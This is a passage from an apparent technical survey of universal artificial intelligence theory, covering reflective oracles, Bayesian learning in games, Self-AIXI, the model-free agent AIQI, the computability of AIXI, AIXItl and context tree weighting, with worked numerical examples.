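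The proof relies on the merging of opinions. Each player's predictions of the others' moves become accurate, so a policy that is best according to those predictions is nearly best against the real opponents. The players need not aim for an equilibrium. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of someone playing rock, paper, scissors against an opponent who has usually chosen rock. A Bayesian player might well choose paper, although the equilibrium policy is to choose at random.

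Some small classes of policies satisfy the condition. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players cooperates or defects. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Kalai and Lehrer considered policies that cooperate until some fixed round, or until either player defects, and defect from then on. If a patient player expects its opponent to start defecting in round 10, its best response is to start in round 9, and that policy is also in the class. But the class leaves out most ways of playing, such as forgiving a single defection.

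Adding a missing policy to an agent's hypothesis class can create an endless need to add more. Suppose player 1's best policy is not among player 2's hypotheses. Adding it changes player 2's mixture, which may change player 2's best policy to one that player 1 has not considered. Adding that policy to player 1's hypotheses may in turn change player 1's best policy, and so on. Including every possible policy does not help, because there are uncountably many and no prior can give them all positive weight. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* explains that the solution has to be a fixed point, a class that already contains the best policies of the agents who use it.

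An environment that contains a second AIXI is generally outside the first one's class of environments. A program can approximate every environment in the class from below, but Leike proved that no program can approximate AIXI's policy in this way. AIXI has to find the action with the highest value, and rising lower bounds on the values do not identify it, because the action with the highest bound can keep changing. If two AIXIs play each other, no theorem guarantees that either will learn to predict the other.

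### Reflective oracles

If two players try to predict each other by running each other's programs, player 1 simulates player 2 simulating player 1, and so on, so neither simulation finishes. In 2015, Benya Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proposed replacing the simulations with a reflective oracle.

An oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions a program may be unable to answer alone. Here, programs can toss coins and ask the oracle questions of the form "Does program T, given input x, output 1 with probability greater than p?" T can use the same oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below p, and may answer at random if it is exactly p.

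The random answers block the diagonal argument that Putnam used against computable predictors. Suppose T queries the oracle on whether T itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle always answered yes, T would always output 0, and if it always answered no, T would always output 1, so either answer would be wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half of the time, T outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, the only case in which the oracle may answer randomly.

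The same thing happens in matching pennies, where two players simultaneously show heads or tails. Player 1 wins if the coins match, and player 2 wins if they differ. Player 1 asks the oracle whether player 2 shows heads with probability greater than 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is yes and tails if no. Player 2 asks the same question about player 1, but shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if no.

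Suppose the oracle always answers yes to player 1. Player 1 then always shows heads, so the oracle answers yes to player 2, who always shows tails. The answer to player 1 should therefore have been no. Starting from no leads to a similar contradiction. The oracle is consistent only if it answers each question with a fair coin toss. Each player then shows heads with probability 1/2, which is the game's only equilibrium.

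The oracle also handles programs that may never stop. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs forever. The oracle answers every question about the program as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number from 0.3 to 0.5, and the program otherwise output 0. This assigns the remaining 0.2 to the two outputs, so the oracle turns every program into a proper probability distribution.

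Fallenstein and colleagues used a fixed-point argument to prove that a reflective oracle exists. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein later proved that at least one such oracle is limit-computable.

### A class that contains its own best players

The class of policies that programs with access to a given reflective oracle can follow includes every computable policy. It also includes the Bayes-optimal policies of players whose hypotheses are the class itself.

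A program can estimate any other program's probabilities by repeatedly halving an interval. It asks whether the probability is above 1/2, then above 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, and ten questions narrow it down to within about 0.001. Next, a program can form a mixture that gives positive weight to every policy in the class, and this mixture is itself in the class. Finally, the program has to choose the better of two actions. It can estimate their values, but no estimate, however precise, can establish that they are exactly equal. It therefore describes to the oracle a program that outputs 1 with probability

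(1 + value of the first action − value of the second) / 2,

and asks whether this exceeds 1/2. If the values are 0.7 and 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers yes and the player takes the first action. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is optimal.

Wyeth and colleagues use this class to satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition. In any computable repeated game whose payoffs the players know, Bayesian players who use such a mixture as their prior come arbitrarily close to equilibrium play. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein suggested this in 2016 but did not fully prove it.

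Earlier theorems had seemed to rule out such a result. John Nachbar showed that, in many games, no class of policies can have all four of these properties: players can learn to predict each other, the class is closed under simple changes such as renaming actions, every player has a nearly best response in the class, and every random policy has a deterministic counterpart that takes only actions the random policy makes reasonably likely. The oracle class lacks the last property. It contains a policy that, in round t, queries the oracle about what the t-th program on a list would do and then does the opposite. Every deterministic policy is on the list, so each one eventually takes an action that this policy would never take.

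Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that players in games like matching pennies generally fail to learn if their payoffs are changed by tiny random amounts. A rational player randomises only when both actions have exactly the same value, and after random changes to the payoffs, an exact tie has probability zero. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class is countable, so it excludes payoffs perturbed by arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also make the two values exactly equal by adjusting the probabilities of programs that never stop. This answers the objection mathematically, but the players may be indifferent because of the oracle rather than because of anything they learn.

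All players must also use the same oracle. Many reflective oracles exist, and they can differ on ties and on programs that run forever. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify assuming a shared oracle for separate agents. They speculate that the assumption might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind.

### Games whose rules are unknown

Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires players to know their payoffs. If they don't, their priors may be dogmatic, like the prior that keeps AIXI on a foolish policy. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1995 that Bayesian players who don't know their payoffs still learn to predict what they will actually see, but may not approach a true equilibrium.

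Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein therefore used Thompson sampling, which keeps exploring. They also gave environments access to the oracle, so that a computable game combined with the other players is itself an environment in the class. A player doesn't need to know the rules, or even that other players exist. Since the class contains each player's true environment, the earlier theorem on Thompson sampling applies, and each player's expected shortfall goes to zero. If the expected shortfall is 0.001, for example, the probability of a shortfall of 0.1 or more is at most 1%.

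In every computable game, for any ε > 0, the probability that every player's policy is within ε of its best response therefore approaches 1. The policies are limit-computable. Wyeth and colleagues give a cleaner version of the proof that handles any finite set of actions directly.

The theorem does not guarantee that the players will do well. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, although both players would earn twice as much by cooperating. As with a single agent, players who have fallen into a trap together can satisfy the theorem.

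### An agent that predicts its own actions

*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game. The player sees the screen and presses buttons, but nothing that happens in the game can change how the player makes decisions. A real agent runs on hardware that obeys the same physical laws as everything else, and its environment can damage or alter that hardware.

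The most direct remedy is to predict actions and percepts together. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's prior to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, as if a single program had produced both the actions and the percepts. It then plans using the resulting probabilities of percepts given actions.

In joint AIXI, unlike in AIXI, the agent's actions change the weights of the hypotheses. Suppose two programs have equal weight. In one, the agent presses the left button with probability 0.9 and always gets a reward of 1. In the other, it presses left with probability 0.1 and always gets 0. The choice of button has no effect on the reward in either program. But pressing left raises the weight of the first program to 0.9, while pressing right lowers it to 0.1, so joint AIXI presses left. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world. Causal decision theory counts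 only an action's effects, so it rates the two buttons equally.

Joint AIXI may have trouble even in a very simple environment where the reward always equals the action, which is either 0 or 1. AIXI's usual mixture includes a short program that copies the action as the reward, and that program keeps its weight whatever the agent does. In the joint prior, every hypothesis also has to predict the actions. A hypothesis that treats actions as coin tosses and copies each one as the reward gives any sequence of n actions a probability of only 2^(−n). A hypothesis that predicts the actions better can therefore gain weight even if it predicts rewards worse.

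Using an earlier theorem by Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, Wyeth and Hutter prove that, for some sequence of actions, the probability the joint prior assigns to the next reward matching the action does not converge to 1. They also prove that rescaling the prior's predictions to add up to 1 fixes this, and that the rescaled prior learns every deterministic environment whatever the actions. Together, these results imply that the remaining uncertainty in the copying example is about whether the sequence will continue, not which reward comes next. Whether rescaling also works in random environments is an open problem.

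The harmful sequence of actions is uncomputable, and Wyeth and Hutter assume that an adversary chooses it. Joint AIXI might never choose it, so they have not shown that the agent fails. They cannot rule out failure either, because joint AIXI, like AIXI, is not in its own class of hypotheses. A reflective oracle would solve this problem by putting the agent's own policy in the class. But an agent with such an oracle has unlimited computing power, so it is unclear how this model would apply to an agent that improves its own program.

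### Cooperation between similar agents

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* defines agents whose hypotheses are universes, each specifying both the agent's policy and its environment. A prior over universes can make the policy and environment correlated. For example, if the agent may be playing against a copy of itself, its own choice is evidence about the other player's choice.

In one of the paper's examples, two identical agents play the repeated prisoner's dilemma and care only about the current round. Each gives weight α to the hypothesis that the other is an exact copy, and weight 1 − α to the hypothesis that the other's policy is an independent draw from the same prior over deterministic policies. With the payoffs above, cooperating has higher expected reward exactly when the probability of facing a copy is above 1/2.

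Suppose α = 0.1. Both agents start by defecting, and each round in which their moves match is evidence that they are copies. Let m be the prior probability that a policy would defect in every round so far. The probability of facing a copy is then

α / (α + (1 − α)m).

If m is 0.14 after three rounds, the probability of facing a copy is 0.44, so the agents defect again. If m is 0.08 after four rounds, the probability is 0.58, and they cooperate from round 5 onwards. This outcome depends on the prior. If the policy of always defecting has a prior weight of 0.2, m can never fall below 0.2, so the probability of facing a copy stays below 0.36 and the agents defect forever.

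The paper argues that simplicity favours cooperation. A universe with two copies of a 1,000-bit policy takes little more than 1,000 bits to specify, while one with two unrelated policies of that length takes about 2,000. The paper also proves that Solomonoff's prior links an agent's policy to its environment for every choice of universal machine. However, the strength of the link depends on the machine, and always defecting is a very simple policy, which works against cooperation in this example.

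The link can also reduce the agent's reward. Suppose α = 0.6 and the opponent is a program that always cooperates, not a copy. The agent cooperates in the first round, sees matching moves and becomes more confident that it faces a copy. It earns 2 in every round, although defecting would have earned 3. Its predictions are accurate, but it never sees what would happen if it defected.

The paper introduces the reflective universal inductor to give such agents a grain of truth. It is a mixture of programs that can all query an oracle about whether the mixture, after history h, gives the next bit b a probability greater than p. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random if the probability is exactly p. The paper proves that a consistent oracle of this kind exists. Unlike a reflective oracle, this oracle does not redistribute the probability of programs that never stop, so the mixture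 stays closer to Solomonoff's.

However, all agents that use the oracle must share one prior, and a program must limit in advance how many questions it asks the oracle per bit of output. The agents can therefore plan only approximately. If they look further ahead and calculate more precisely over time, each eventually acts almost optimally by its own beliefs, and those beliefs correctly predict what it will see. If they always look the same number of steps ahead, an unfavourable universal machine can prevent this.

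### Doing without a grain of truth

A different approach is to accept that the true environment may be too complex for any hypothesis to describe in full. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began publishing such a theory, infra-Bayesianism, in 2020. Each of its hypotheses is a set of environments that share some regularity and may differ in every other way. The agent judges a policy under a hypothesis by the policy's lowest expected reward across the environments in the set.

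For example, player 1 in matching pennies might hypothesize that the opponent shows heads with probability at least 0.7 in every even-numbered round and does anything in the others. If so, player 1 can guarantee an average of at least (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6 wins per round by showing heads in even rounds and choosing at random in odd ones. This holds even if the opponent's behaviour in odd rounds is uncomputable.

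An agent with several such hypotheses gives each one a prior weight and chooses the policy with the highest weighted average of guaranteed rewards. Kosoy and Appel proved a counterpart of Hutter's theorem on self-optimising policies: if some policy approaches the best possible guarantee under every hypothesis as the agent's horizon grows, the agent's policy does too. In that case, if the true environment belongs to one of the sets, the agent eventually earns at least about as much as anyone could guarantee from knowing only that set. The proof can follow Hutter's, with guaranteed rewards in place of expected ones.

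This guarantee may be low if the set excludes few environments, and an agent that plans for the worst may pass up opportunities that a bolder agent would take. The approach still assumes that the true environment belongs to one of the sets, though this is a weaker condition than a grain of truth. Traps also remain a problem, because there may be no policy that approaches the best guarantee under every hypothesis.

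Updating is also more complicated. Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent draws a ball without seeing it. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins 1. If not, the agent learns this and bets on red or black, winning 1 if it is correct. Before the draw, planning to bet on black guarantees a win probability of 2/3, because it wins on all 60 black and yellow balls. Planning to bet on red guarantees only 1/3. But after the agent learns that the ball is not yellow, the probability of black could be as low as 0, while the probability of red is at least 1/3. An agent that updates each distribution separately and then considers the worst case would switch to red.

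Kosoy and Appel's update rule avoids this reversal by also recording, for each distribution, what the agent would have won if the ball had been yellow. The agent still values black at 2/3 and red at 1/3, so it keeps to its plan. In general, the agent has to keep track of the rewards it would have received in histories it knows did not happen.

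## Agents that predict their own returns

AIXI chooses an action by planning everything it will do afterwards. An agent can instead learn to predict the return from each action, given how it actually behaves later, and take the action with the highest prediction. It optimises only its current action, but the returns it learns to expect rise as its later choices improve. Wyeth and colleagues suggest that people may plan this way too, since we make plans without knowing which strategy we will end up following.

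The return is the discounted sum of future rewards, so a policy's value is its expected return. An action's value under a policy is the expected return from taking that action now and following the policy afterwards.

### Self-AIXI

*Self-Predictive Universal AI* (Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, 2023) defines Self-AIXI, an agent that has the usual mixture ξ over environments and a second mixture ζ over policies. It uses ζ to predict its own actions. The agent updates ζ on the actions it takes, just as it updates ξ on percepts. In each cycle it takes the action with the highest expected return under ξ, assuming that it will then act as ζ predicts.

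For example, suppose that in each round the agent can either take a reward of 0.6 or enter a room with two buttons, one of which gives a reward of 1 and the other 0. It knows the rewards but at first thinks it would press either button with probability 1/2. Entering therefore seems worth 0.5, so it takes the 0.6. If it does enter, it will press the button that gives 1, because the only choice left is which button to press. With a prior of one imaginary press of each button, it then expects to press the better one with probability 2/3. Entering now seems worth 0.67, so the agent enters in every later round. AIXI would enter in the first round, because it would plan to press the better button.

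Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance approaches AIXI's if the class of policies in ζ contains Self-AIXI's own policy and the agent is "sensible off-policy", a condition on actions the agent does not take.

### The gap in the proof

Wyeth (2025) criticises both assumptions in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*. Catt and colleagues give no example of a policy class that contains Self-AIXI's policy, though reflective oracles can supply one. The more serious objection is that the off-policy condition "essentially assumes the conclusion".

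Wyeth's example is an agent that wants to get from one island to another. Suppose staying put gives a reward of 0.5 in every cycle. Jumping into the sea gives 0, and in the next cycle the agent can either swim to the other island, for a reward of 1 forever, or sink, for a reward of 0 forever. With γ = 0.9, jumping and then swimming is worth 0.9. The agent would swim if it jumped, but it has never been in the water, and its self-model gives swimming a probability of only 0.4. Jumping therefore seems to be worth 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, which is less than the 0.5 for staying, so the agent stays and never learns that it would swim.

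The off-policy condition limits the shortfall, which is the optimal value minus the value of acting as the self-model predicts. The expected shortfall after the worst possible action must be less than 1/γ times the expected shortfall after the agent's own action. In the example, the shortfall is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 after staying and 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 after jumping. The shortfall after jumping is 1.5 times as large, and 1/γ is only about 1.11, so the condition fails. If the agent stays, the condition can hold only if 0.9 times the probability of swimming is more than 0.5. But then jumping would look better than staying and the agent would not stay, so the condition rules out the mistake that the theorem is meant to show the agent avoids.

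Catt and colleagues conjecture that the condition holds except in exotic classes of environments. Wyeth proposed a replacement theorem for an agent that is almost certain of the true environment and of how it chooses its own actions. Wyeth later marked the theorem as broken because such an agent can underestimate actions it never takes.

AIXI would jump, because it plans the swim itself. But planning has a drawback when an agent does not fully control its later actions. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site, where radiation in some rooms can flip bits in its hardware and make it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms because it would plan to behave properly each time. An agent that predicts its own actions could learn that it misbehaves there.

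*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that Self-AIXI does not consider itself part of its environment, because it uses separate mixtures for actions and percepts. Wyeth argues that the separation matters little if both mixtures cover everything that programs with a reflective oracle can compute. A single mixture over actions and percepts then gives every history the same probability as the two separate mixtures, to within a constant factor. Self-AIXI can therefore approximately learn that its actions and its environment are linked.

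### Predicting returns directly

Self-AIXI still uses a model of the environment to estimate returns. Most practical reinforcement learning is model-free, meaning it learns values or policies directly from experience. Whether a model-free agent could be optimal in general environments was an open problem until *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) introduced AIQI, short for "Universal AI with Q-Induction", where Q is the usual symbol for an action's value.

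AIQI predicts a simplified return. It counts only the rewards in the next H cycles and rounds the result down to one of M levels:

z = (1 − γ)(rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …), over H cycles, rounded down to a multiple of 1/M.

For example, let γ = 0.5, H = 3 and M = 10. If the next three rewards are 1, 0 and 1, the sum is 0.5 × (1 + 0 + 0.25) = 0.625, so z = 0.6.

To learn from past returns, the agent would like to write each one into its history next to the action that led to it. But it does not know a return until all H rewards have arrived, so the returns for the latest H − 1 cycles are always missing. AIQI therefore inserts a return only once every N cycles, where N is at least H. With H = 3 and N = 4, the history it uses in cycle 9 is

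a₁z₁e₁ a₂e₂ a₃e₃ a₄e₄ a₅z₅e₅ a₆e₆ a₇e₇ a₈e₈ a₉,

and it has to predict z₉. The latest return in this history, z₅, depends on the rewards in cycles 5 to 7, which the agent has already received. In cycle 10 it inserts z₂ and z₆ instead. AIQI needs N separate predictors, one for each possible remainder when the cycle number is divided by N.

Each predictor is a Bayesian mixture of hypotheses that assign probabilities to the next return and need not predict observations. Only returns change the hypotheses' weights.

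For each action, AIQI calculates the expected return under the mixture. With probability 1 − τ, it takes the action with the highest expected return, and otherwise it picks an action uniformly at random. This is called epsilon-greedy exploration, although Kim and Lee write τ for the exploration probability and use ε for the agent's tolerated shortfall.

The table shows settings that guarantee a long-run shortfall of at most ε.

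| Setting | Condition | For ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration probability τ | At most ε(1 − γ)/10 | At most 0.001 |
| Return levels M | At least 10/(ε(1 − γ)) | At least 1,000 |
| Horizon H | Later rewards carry at most ε(1 − γ)/10 of the weight | 66 cycles |
| Period N | At least H + ln(ε/5)/ln γ | At least 104 cycles |

The guarantee also requires a grain of truth, meaning that the hypotheses must include the true probabilities of AIQI's returns, which depend on AIQI's own future actions. A reflective oracle again provides a suitable class of hypotheses.

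### Why looking one step ahead is enough

The proof first shows that the predictions become accurate. Each mixture gives the true return probabilities some positive weight, so its predictions converge to them for the actions AIQI takes. Random exploration extends this to the other actions. With two actions and τ = 0.001, AIQI takes each action with probability at least 0.0005, so if its predictions for either one stayed badly wrong, its overall predictions would stay wrong too. The same is true of short sequences of actions. N must exceed H because the proof needs the extra N − H cycles to cover sequences of that length without using returns the agent does not yet know.

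Next, consider how much AIQI could gain by changing only its current action and then carrying on as usual. Kim and Lee call this the one-step gap. Once the predictions are accurate, it comes only from rounding, ignored later rewards and exploration. In the example, it is at most

2 × (0.001 + 0.001) + 2 × 0.001 = 0.006.

A small one-step gap does not by itself make a policy good. The agent on the island has a one-step gap under its own self-model of zero, because jumping looks worse than staying. The last part of the proof therefore bounds the total gap, meaning the shortfall from the optimal policy:

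total gap now ≤ one-step gap now + γ × expected total gap in the next cycle.

The expectation is conditioned on the action for which AIQI's value falls furthest below the optimal value, even if AIQI would rarely take that action. Applying the inequality 39 times leaves a final term of at most 0.9³⁹, which is less than 0.02. The one-step gaps sum to at most 0.006 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.06. The remaining prediction errors eventually contribute less than 0.02, so the total is at most 0.1.

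The same method also works for Self-AIXI. Kim and Lee show that if Self-AIXI also takes random actions with a fixed probability, it becomes nearly optimal without the disputed off-policy condition, though its policy class must still contain its own policy. In the island example, such an agent would eventually jump at random and then almost certainly swim.

### What AIQI guarantees

AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that in every environment in the class, with probability 1, its shortfall eventually stays below any tolerance larger than ε. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, achieves this in all computable environments for ε below 1/4. AIQI never stops exploring, so its shortfall may not go to zero. Inq's shortfall does go to zero, but Inq plans with an explicit mixture of environments.

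AIQI is also approximately Bayes-optimal in the long run, although it never calculates the mixture ξ. Its value in ξ eventually comes within about ε of the highest possible value, because its shortfall in ξ is at most the posterior average of its shortfalls in the individual environments.

If several AIQI agents play together and each has a grain of truth about the environment the others create, their policies converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium.

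These guarantees apply when AIQI generates its own data. AIXI is self-optimising even when the data come from another policy, but Kim and Lee prove that AIQI is not. Suppose each round has two moves. Going left then right gives a reward of 1, going left twice gives 0, and starting with right gives 0.1 whatever follows. If the data come from a policy that usually starts with left and then goes right only 5% of the time, starting with left has an average return of 0.05. AIQI learns this average and starts with right, for a reward of 0.1. AIXI can learn the reward for each pair of moves from the same data, and plan to go left and then right.

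AIQI would eventually recover if it took over after a finite amount of such data. Its own random actions could have produced the same history with positive probability, so the long-run guarantee still holds after that history.

### Experiments

Both papers test approximations against MC-AIXI-CTW, a program that approximates AIXI by learning a model with limited memory and sampling possible futures. Catt and colleagues ran each agent once on five small tasks for 10,000 cycles, with 500 simulated futures per decision. The table gives the average reward per cycle over the last 2,000 cycles.

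| Task | AIXI approximation | Self-AIXI approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 1.98 | 1.93 |
| Biased rock, paper, scissors | 0.17 | 0.22 |
| Cheese maze | −1.0 | 1.08 |
| Tiger | −0.29 | 0.5 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.0 | 0.24 |

Catt and colleagues consider the differences in the first two tasks insignificant. Self-prediction helped in the other three, though a single run per task is weak evidence. The Self-AIXI approximation still searched ahead, so the experiment does not test self-prediction as a replacement for planning. The approximation used its self-model to choose actions within the simulated futures, while the other agent chose them at random.

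Kim and Lee's version of AIQI does no search. They tested it on poker, rock-paper-scissors and the grid, with eight runs of each. The horizons were 2, 4 and 12 cycles, with 9, 9 and 13 return levels, respectively. The exploration rate started at 99.9% and fell towards a minimum of 1%. AIQI earned more reward than MC-AIXI-CTW for the same computing time in all three tasks.

That comparison measures learning speed per second rather than per cycle of experience. AIQI ran for 100,000 cycles and MC-AIXI-CTW for 10,000, because MC-AIXI-CTW simulated 200 futures before each decision, or 40 in the grid. Kim and Lee note that MC-AIXI-CTW can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. They set N equal to H, leaving out the extra cycles the proof needs, so the theorem does not cover the version they tested.

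### Learning speed, world models and traps

AIQI can be nearly optimal in the long run without an explicit model of the world, though it may still have an implicit one. In the class built with a reflective oracle, the correct return-predictor can compute its predictions by running the true environment together with AIQI's policy. But AIQI's mixtures give only probabilities of returns, which could make the agent harder to inspect. People can examine Self-AIXI's beliefs about the environment and about itself separately, which Catt and colleagues consider a safety advantage.

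The theorem gives no useful limit on how long learning takes. With two actions and the settings in the table, the proof applies only once the predicted probabilities are within about 5 × 10^(−130) of the true ones. It needs this accuracy because AIQI might take a particular sequence of 39 actions only by exploring at every step, which has a probability of about 10^(−129). AIQI may learn much faster in practice, but the proof does not show that it will.

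Like other asymptotic guarantees, this one does not protect the agent from traps. Suppose one of two actions is always fatal. Even after AIQI has learned to avoid it, exploration selects it with probability 0.0005 in each cycle, so the agent has a 99.3% chance of dying within 10,000 cycles. Kim and Lee suggest replacing random exploration with a more sophisticated method, such as seeking knowledge. This might speed up learning but would not remove the danger.

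## What can be computed

AIXI is uncomputable, but some uncomputable quantities are easier to approximate than others. Solomonoff's predictions are limit-computable, which means a program can produce answers that converge to them. Leike and Hutter (2015) argue in *On the Computability of AIXI* that an ideal agent must be at least limit-computable to guide practical research, and they work out which versions of AIXI meet this requirement.

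### Degrees of uncomputability

The arithmetical hierarchy sorts problems by the oracles a machine would need to solve them. Level 1 contains the computable problems. Level 2 contains those a machine could solve with an oracle that decides which ordinary programs halt, and these are exactly the limit-computable problems. Level 3 requires an oracle that also decides which programs using the first oracle halt, and level 4 requires one that does the same for programs using the level 3 oracle. An ordinary computer cannot approximate anything above level 2.

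The table gives the levels that Leike and Hutter prove are sufficient. An ε-optimal agent's value is always within ε of the best possible.

| Agent | Exactly optimal | ε-optimal |
|---|---|---|
| AIXI, endless life, rewards count only if interaction never ends | 4 | 3 |
| AIXI, endless life, every reward counts | 3 | 2 |
| AIXI, fixed lifetime | 3 | 2 |
| Agent that knows a computable environment that never ends | 2 | 1 |

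The first row is Hutter's 2005 definition, which ignores rewards from histories that end. Suppose action A gives a reward of 1 and then the interaction ends, while action B gives 0.01 and then zero reward forever. The agent chooses B. To apply this definition, the agent would have to know whether a program will return a percept in every future cycle, and running the program for a finite time cannot confirm that. The Bellman equation instead counts each reward as it arrives. If rewards are never negative, looking further ahead can only add to the total, which makes the value limit-computable. The same difficulty arises in prediction. Removing every program that eventually stops from Solomonoff's prior raises its predictions from level 2 to level 3, at least for some universal machines.

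Ties between actions explain the difference between the two columns. If two actions have equal value, a program's estimates may keep changing which one is ahead, so its choice never settles. An agent that accepts small losses can stop when its estimates are close enough. If each estimate is within 0.005 of the true value, the chosen action is at most 0.01 worse than the best one. With a discount factor of 0.9, repeating such errors in every cycle reduces value by at most 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1. The tolerance can also shrink over time so that the loss goes to zero.

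No version of AIXI is computable, whichever universal machine it uses. Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy π. Then some computable environment gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent follows π, and a reward of 1 at every step after it first departs from π. Suppose this environment has a prior weight of 0.001. AIXI follows π and receives no reward, so by on-policy convergence the value it expects falls towards 0. But the environment is deterministic and fits everything the agent has seen, so its weight never falls, and the expected value of departing from π is always at least 0.001. Eventually departing has a higher expected value than following π, which contradicts the assumption that π is AIXI's policy.

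Even an ε-optimal version of AIXI is incomputable on some universal machines. Leike and Hutter construct one on which the agent sometimes observes an encoded program. One action then gives a reward of 1/2, and the other gives a reward of 1 if the program halts but otherwise ends the interaction. The values of the two actions differ by at least 1/8, so any agent within 1/9 of the optimum would solve the halting problem.

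A limit-computable agent can eventually learn to act well. BayesExp alternates between seeking information and seeking reward. It relies on optimal policies that are generally not limit-computable, but *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* gives a limit-computable version that is still weakly asymptotically optimal.

### AIXItl

Limit computability still sets no time limit on an agent's decisions. Hutter therefore defined AIXItl, which considers only programs of at most l bits that run for at most t steps per cycle.

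AIXItl searches over policies, which may use any clever method that fits within these limits. Hutter rejects the more obvious approach of restricting AIXI's mixture to environments that programs within the limits can compute, then searching all possible futures. The resulting agent would be guaranteed to outperform only other agents that search by brute force, and in chess, a brute-force player with a reasonable amount of time is very weak.

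In each cycle, every candidate policy outputs an action and an estimate of its own future reward under the universal mixture. AIXItl takes the action with the highest estimate. To stop a bad policy from winning with an inflated estimate, AIXItl admits only policies with a formal proof that their estimates are never too high. Before its first cycle, it generates every string of a chosen length P, checks which strings are valid proofs of this kind, and keeps the corresponding programs of at most l bits. If a program produces no output within t steps, its estimate for that cycle counts as 0.

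Finding the proofs takes on the order of P² × 2^P steps, and each later cycle takes on the order of 2^l × t. If P is 1,000 bits, finding the proofs takes about 10³⁰⁷ steps. With l = 100 and t = 1,000,000, each later cycle takes about 10³⁶ steps.

The theorem states that AIXItl's estimate is always at least as high as that of any policy within the limits that has a short enough proof. This does not guarantee that AIXItl gets at least as much reward. If one policy has a value and an estimate of 0.5, and another has a value of 0.9 but a justifiable estimate of only 0.2, AIXItl follows the first. Hutter doubts that good decisions are ever completely separate from a process of justifying them, but concedes that it may not be possible to turn the justification into a provable estimate in reasonable time.

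Policies with high provable estimates exist, given enough time. A program can approximate the optimal value from below, stop after a fixed number of steps and report the number it has reached, which is never too high. This works because Hutter does not divide by the probability of the history. Dividing would produce a ratio that no program can approximate from below.

AIXItl may also follow a different policy in each cycle, so a policy must be able to continue what another began. Hutter compares this to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

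Decrypting a message can be easy to learn but hard to compute. The public key of the RSA cipher contains the product of two large primes, and anyone who finds the primes can read the message. A short program can find them by trying every possible factor. Because AIXI ignores how long the program runs, it needs very little information to learn this method. AIXItl could also decrypt the message, but only with an impractical amount of preparation.

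### Prediction in reasonable time

Ciphers also limit what an efficient predictor can learn. Suppose a program expands a secret 256-bit key into a million bits that look random. Solomonoff's predictor has a total log loss of at most 256 bits plus the length of the program and a constant, so it soon predicts the output almost perfectly. But if the cipher is secure, no efficient algorithm can do noticeably better than guessing.

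Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, survey when prediction from short programs can be efficient. Complexity becomes computable when running time is limited, because one can try every program of at most s bits and check whether any of them prints the string within t steps. Whether there is a much faster way is an open question. An efficient method for telling compressible strings from random ones would often be enough to build an efficient learner, even if it did not find the short programs. However, learning from every source that can be sampled efficiently is intractable under standard cryptographic conjectures. Goldberg and colleagues add that efficient algorithms are more likely to exist for narrower classes of sources.

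### An exact mixture over a smaller class

In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (2009), Veness, Ng and colleagues built the first practical agent modelled directly on AIXI by choosing such a narrower class. Their agent, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces programs with prediction suffix trees, which predict the next bit from the most recent ones. The number of recent bits a tree uses can depend on their values. For example, it might use only the last bit if that bit is 1, but the last two if it is 0.

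Each leaf of a tree corresponds to one context and counts the bits that have followed it. After a zeros and b ones, it gives another 1 a probability of

(b + 1/2) / (a + b + 1).

After three ones and one zero, the probability that the next bit is a one is 3.5/5 = 0.7. The prior favours small trees by giving a tree with c nodes, not counting leaves at the maximum depth, a weight of 2^(−c).

There are about 10¹⁸¹ trees of depth at most 10, so the agent cannot update them one by one. The context tree weighting algorithm, developed in the 1990s for predicting and compressing data, computes the exact mixture over all of them while updating only 11 nodes per bit. It keeps one full tree and calculates for each node

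P(node) = 1/2 × (probability from the node's own counts) + 1/2 × P(left child) × P(right child).

At the maximum depth, only the node's own counts matter. At every other node, one half corresponds to ignoring further context and the other to using it. The product at each node covers every combination of left and right continuations, so the algorithm never has to list them.

For example, let the maximum depth be 1, and suppose the bits 1, 0, 1, 0 follow an initial 0. Without context, the counts give this sequence a probability of 1/2 × 1/4 × 1/2 × 3/8 = 3/128. With one bit of context, each 0 is followed by 1 and each 1 by 0, so each of the two leaves has seen the same bit twice, with probability 1/2 × 3/4 = 3/8. Their product is 9/64, which is six times as large. The tree with context therefore has a posterior weight of 6/7. The mixture gives a 1 next with probability

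6/7 × 5/6 + 1/7 × 1/2 = 11/14, or about 0.79.

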